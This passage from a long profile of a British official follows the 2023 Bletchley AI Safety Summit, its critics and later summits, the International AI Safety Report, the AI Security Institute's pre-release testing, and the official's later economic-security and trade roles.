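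A second group of critics objected to the guest list. Connected by Data, which campaigns for the public to have a say over data and AI, organised an open letter with the digital rights campaigners ORG and the Trades Union Congress. More than 100 signatories asked for communities, civil society and workers to have a voice, according to Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023). Connected by Data also ran a People's Panel on AI with 11 members of the public.

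Emran Mian, the senior official who gave evidence beside Clifford, answered that civil society groups had attended and were not all concerned with the same kind of risk. He thought the press had "massively oversold" the divide between groups worried about present harms and companies worried about existential ones. About 150 representatives came over the two days, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Mian's reply shows that the organisers invited a range of specialist organisations, but it doesn't address the letter's larger point that people whose jobs and public services AI would change had little part in setting the agenda.

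Another concern was that the companies had too much influence. Large developers may welcome regulation if it keeps smaller competitors out, and Martin counted this among the main challenges the summit had left. Clifford replied that the testing agreement put the burden on the few very large companies building the most powerful models and spared the small firms that use them. This answers the worry about competition fairly well, but voluntary scrutiny is still a problem because the companies that most need it have the strongest reason to stop cooperating.

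Other critics found the texts empty. The Lowy Institute's *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, subtitled "Good optics, less substance", dismissed the outcome as a jumble of platitudes. In TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, Perrigo (2023) reported limited but meaningful progress, with few details on how governments would get early access to models. Martin also found both agreements thin and thought Bletchley was more a conference than a summit. Clifford said the declaration had to stay fairly general because countries with very different views, especially the US and China, were signing it. A more detailed text would almost certainly have had fewer signatures.

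Martin and Cuéllar still judged the summit a success, and Cuéllar called it a major diplomatic achievement. Both knew the subject well, but neither was a detached observer. Martin taught at the school where Black was a fellow. Carnegie had advised the British government on the summit and had argued for the scientific panel and testing before release. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* was more restrained, calling it a brief success for Sunak that voters were unlikely to notice much.

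### Clifford's part and Black's

Clifford did most of the public work. He answered the public's questions on X on 2 October, and he, not Black, gave the evidence to MPs. The government's announcements mention Black only together with Clifford and quote ministers rather than either man. They record no meeting or trip by Black alone. On 26 September, the day after the government published the summit's scope, Black gave his lecture on sanctions in Oxford. The former digital minister Matt Warman named Clifford and Hogarth when he praised the organisers to PoliticsHome.

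Clifford said in evidence that he had done a lot of work with the Chinese government, and he described close contact with the European Commission and with the White House, at first weekly and then daily. He left the hearing to catch a train to Paris and hand over to the French negotiating team. His account doesn't support a neat division in which Black dealt with the governments and Clifford with the companies. When Clifford said "we" he may often have meant Black as well, but he didn't credit Black with any particular negotiation.

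The summit's design resembled the G7 summits that Black knew. The negotiators settled the main text in advance, and the host issued chair's statements for the separate sessions. Clifford called the smaller group the "G7-plus-plus". Black may well have contributed some of this design, but Mian told the committee that the officials who worked on the summit had also worked on the G7's AI talks, so Black was not the only person who knew the method.

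After the summit, Black discussed its achievements with Jennifer Jackett, an Australian researcher, on the podcast episode *How artificial intelligence is changing the rules of policymaking*. His appointment, like Clifford's, was for this summit only. Bell asked whether Black would represent the Prime Minister at the next summits, and Clifford said he believed Black was returning to his fellowship. Mian said the government had not decided who would lead the work from then on.

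## After the summit: his later posts and the fate of its agreements, 2024 to 2026

Black returned to the Cabinet Office in February 2024 as Deputy National Security Adviser, still working on economics. By July 2025 he was also Director General for European and Global Issues, according to the witness list for a Business and Trade Sub-Committee hearing that month.

*National Security Adviser* (Jarvis, 2025), a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, describes the job of the three deputies as it stood in November 2025. They coordinated policy with directors general across government, acted as secretaries to the National Security Council and chaired its meetings of officials. One of their three fields, "International Economics and Global Issues", closely matches Black's titles.

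### The economic security framework

Black told the MPs that the centre of government sent sudden crises to the COBR emergency committee and slower, strategic problems to a standing group that he and another deputy chaired. The group's members came from the departments, the agencies and professions such as government science. The group reported to Pat McFadden, the Cabinet Office minister who decided on foreign investment cases.

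The standing group probably became more important after the Labour government abolished the ministerial sub-committee on economic security. Oppong-Asare (2024), in *National Security Council*, gave Parliament the official explanation that the full Council now considered the subject itself. But the Council has many other subjects to consider, and McFadden told the MPs that ministers dealt with economic security "probably more deeply and regularly" outside its formal sessions, which leaves officials much to prepare and settle.

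The Center on Global Energy Policy (2026) announced Black's fellowship at Columbia and credited him with overseeing "the development of the UK's economic security framework" and the implementation of new powers. The framework consists largely of recent laws and rules on foreign investment, public procurement and exports. Under the National Security and Investment Act, for example, companies must notify the government of certain acquisitions in 17 sensitive areas of the economy, and ministers can block a deal or attach conditions. McFadden said there were 70 or 80 cases a month and thought the government cleared about 95 per cent of them.

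Black's job included coordinating this system, so the credit is plausible, but it is harder to connect him with particular changes. In April 2024, two months after his return, the Deputy Prime Minister announced more stress-testing and exercises within government and more security-cleared analysts, according to a UK government press release. Black had asked for stress-testing in his Oxford lecture. But the plan for more analysts came from the Integrated Review Refresh, a foreign and security policy paper of March 2023, which predates his report. In *Economic Security* (2024), the Cabinet Office also promised to fine-tune investment screening, with a few exemptions and clearer guidance, after consulting businesses.

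The framework was also loosely defined. When the MP Sarah Edwards asked for a definition of economic security, McFadden said the government had not settled on one, because a specific definition might soon be out of date or cause legal trouble. He instead offered three verbs: promote, protect and partner.

At the hearing, Black said Britain had proposed economic security as a separate G7 agenda item in 2021, when this seemed novel, and that Japan made it the centrepiece of its presidency "three or four years later". Japan held the presidency in 2023, only two years later, which if anything strengthens his point about how fast the subject moved. He was on leave that year, so he can claim some credit for the start of this work but less for its high point.

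He also said that G7 governments cooperated by comparing notes as they wrote their laws on investment, procurement and export controls, and ended up with slightly different rules. Britain, he added, held separate economic security dialogues with Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea, and had included similar cooperation in its recent agreements with the EU and the US. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said that Britain had less in common with some of these countries than before.

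### The trade talks and his departure

Columbia says Black "played a key role" in Britain's trade strategy after Brexit, including negotiations with the Trump and Biden administrations and with the EU, and in coordinating these with talks with Australia, India, the Gulf states and South Korea. It doesn't say which agreements he worked on, or whether it means Trump's first term, his second or both.

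Britain reached agreements with India, the US and the EU in May 2025, while Black was in office. McFadden gave the MPs an example of why the negotiations had to be coordinated. Britain wanted a deal with the EU on food and animal health standards, so its negotiators had to avoid giving the Americans anything that would rule one out. An official responsible for both economics and Europe would naturally have worked on this.

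At the hearing, though, McFadden named Douglas Alexander, the trade minister, as closely involved in negotiating the American agreement, and nobody credited Black with any part of it. Formal trade negotiations also had their own senior official for much of the period. The UK government's *New Year Honours 2024 Overseas and International List* (2023) describes Crawford Falconer as chief trade negotiation adviser at the Department for Business and Trade. Black therefore probably worked more on keeping the different talks consistent with each other and with security policy than on bargaining over tariffs. There is even less detail on technology, as the biography mentions no technology agreements apart from those of the AI summit.

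Black was still in post on 9 July 2025, and Columbia says his service ended in 2025, so he left in the second half of that year. Neither Columbia nor Ditchley gives a reason. He had already given up the sherpa's role, since an Aspen Security Forum biography written while he was deputy adviser lists it among his previous posts.

There is no known official record of a knighthood for Black, and neither the committee's transcript nor Columbia's announcement uses the title "Sir" for him. The Gazette's *Honours and Awards* (2024) lists March 2024 honours for others connected with the AI summit, but not for Black. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, received a knighthood, and Matt Clifford and Ian Hogarth received CBEs, a lower honour.

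### Columbia, Ditchley and private advice

The Center on Global Energy Policy announced on 12 May 2026 that Black would be a distinguished visiting fellow. At the same time, it appointed Rania Al-Mashat, a former Egyptian planning minister, and Dan Brouillette, US energy secretary under Trump. Fellows contribute to research and publications, take part in events and meet students.

The appointments came during a conflict in the Middle East that had disrupted energy supplies and led countries to release emergency oil stocks. In his statement, Black said recent months had "reasserted energy's place at the nexus of geopolitics". He said that balancing affordable energy, security and the transition to cleaner sources was one of the most consequential choices for policymakers, and that they needed rigorous, objective analysis to make it. He did not say how he would strike that balance. The question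 is close to the one he asked at Oxford about prosperity and security, with climate policy added.

The Ditchley Foundation, where he is also a fellow, says the clients he advises on geopolitics and AI include foundations, but it doesn't name them or describe the advice. He has said very little in public about AI since returning to government in 2024. His two answers to the MPs in 2025 don't mention it, and neither does his statement for Columbia. His 2024 report and the podcast he recorded after the summit are still the best guides to his views on AI, though both are old for a field that changes this quickly.

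The UK government's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* require officials of Black's rank to apply for permission before taking any new job or appointment within two years of leaving the civil service. The rules are meant to stop an employer from gaining an unfair advantage through a former official's knowledge of unannounced policy or competitors' secrets. This is a real concern with a former official in economic security, because companies have a lot to gain from knowing what the government will restrict next.

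The Civil Service Commission considers each application and the Prime Minister decides. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments gave the advice until 13 October 2025. Officials at this level generally may not lobby the government on behalf of a new employer for two years after leaving, though the Commission can shorten or modify the ban. Black may therefore be able to explain to an investor how export controls work, but he normally could not ask a former colleague to change them. If he left in the second half of 2025, these rules apply to him until the second half of 2027.

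The Civil Service Commission usually publishes its advice once a person has taken up a job or an employer has announced it. Black was not in *Business Appointment Rules*, the Commission's register of published cases, when the register covered 36 people. The register has since grown, and any advice from before October 2025 would have come from the old committee. His absence from that version therefore doesn't show that he failed to apply.

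### The later summits

South Korea and France held the summits they had promised at Bletchley, and India held a fourth. The Seoul summit in May 2024 produced firmer promises from companies than Bletchley had. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, agreed to publish policies for managing severe risks and to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

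The agreement among governments was already weakening. China took part in Seoul but did not join the 27 countries and the EU that signed the ministers' statement.

France then widened the subject at its AI Action Summit in February 2025, giving much of the programme to jobs, investment and AI for the public good. About 60 countries, this time including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The US refused, and so did Britain, which had brought the US and China together on the Bletchley text fifteen months earlier. The British government said the new statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety.

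India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, focused on development and wider access to AI. This focus addressed Clifford's open question about what countries without their own advanced models should gain. More than 80 countries, including the US and China, endorsed the summit's voluntary declaration.

Governments came back to each summit, as Clifford had hoped, but as the agenda grew they had less time to check earlier promises on safety. Still, the broader summits suited many more countries, for which access to AI is a more immediate problem than controlling the most advanced models. A series limited to frontier risks might well have lost most of its members.

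### The scientific report

The scientific report did much better. Yoshua Bengio's team met the deadline, publishing an interim report in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. The full *International AI Safety Report* followed in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026, each shortly before a summit. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, with an advisory panel of nominees from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD.

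The MP Aaron Bell was partly right to worry about the group's speed. In October and November 2025 the team issued two shorter "key updates", because too much was changing between annual editions. The report still makes no policy recommendations, so governments can accept its findings without acting on them. But it has given them a common account of the evidence, even as they have disagreed about the summits' purpose.

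### The institute and access before release

Britain renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit. Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This narrower focus returned it to something like the agenda of September 2023 and disappointed people who had wanted "safety" to cover discrimination.

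The institute continued testing after its name changed, and by December 2025 it had evaluated more than 30 advanced models. Its researchers found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested, although this took much longer on some newer models.

Companies had agreed to let the institute test models before release, but whether they did so has varied by company and by model. In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta had not yet given the institute access to their forthcoming models. Cooperation then improved, and late that year the British institute and its American counterpart published joint results from their pre-release tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1.

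These tests show that the arrangement could work and that companies would let two governments publish findings about their products. However, the Bletchley agreement gave the institute no power to stop or delay a release.

Google's handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro showed how much the agreements still depended on the company developing a model. TIME reported in August 2025 that Google had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it to the public that March. Sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them, and neither the Bletchley nor the Seoul agreement specified who should settle such disputes.
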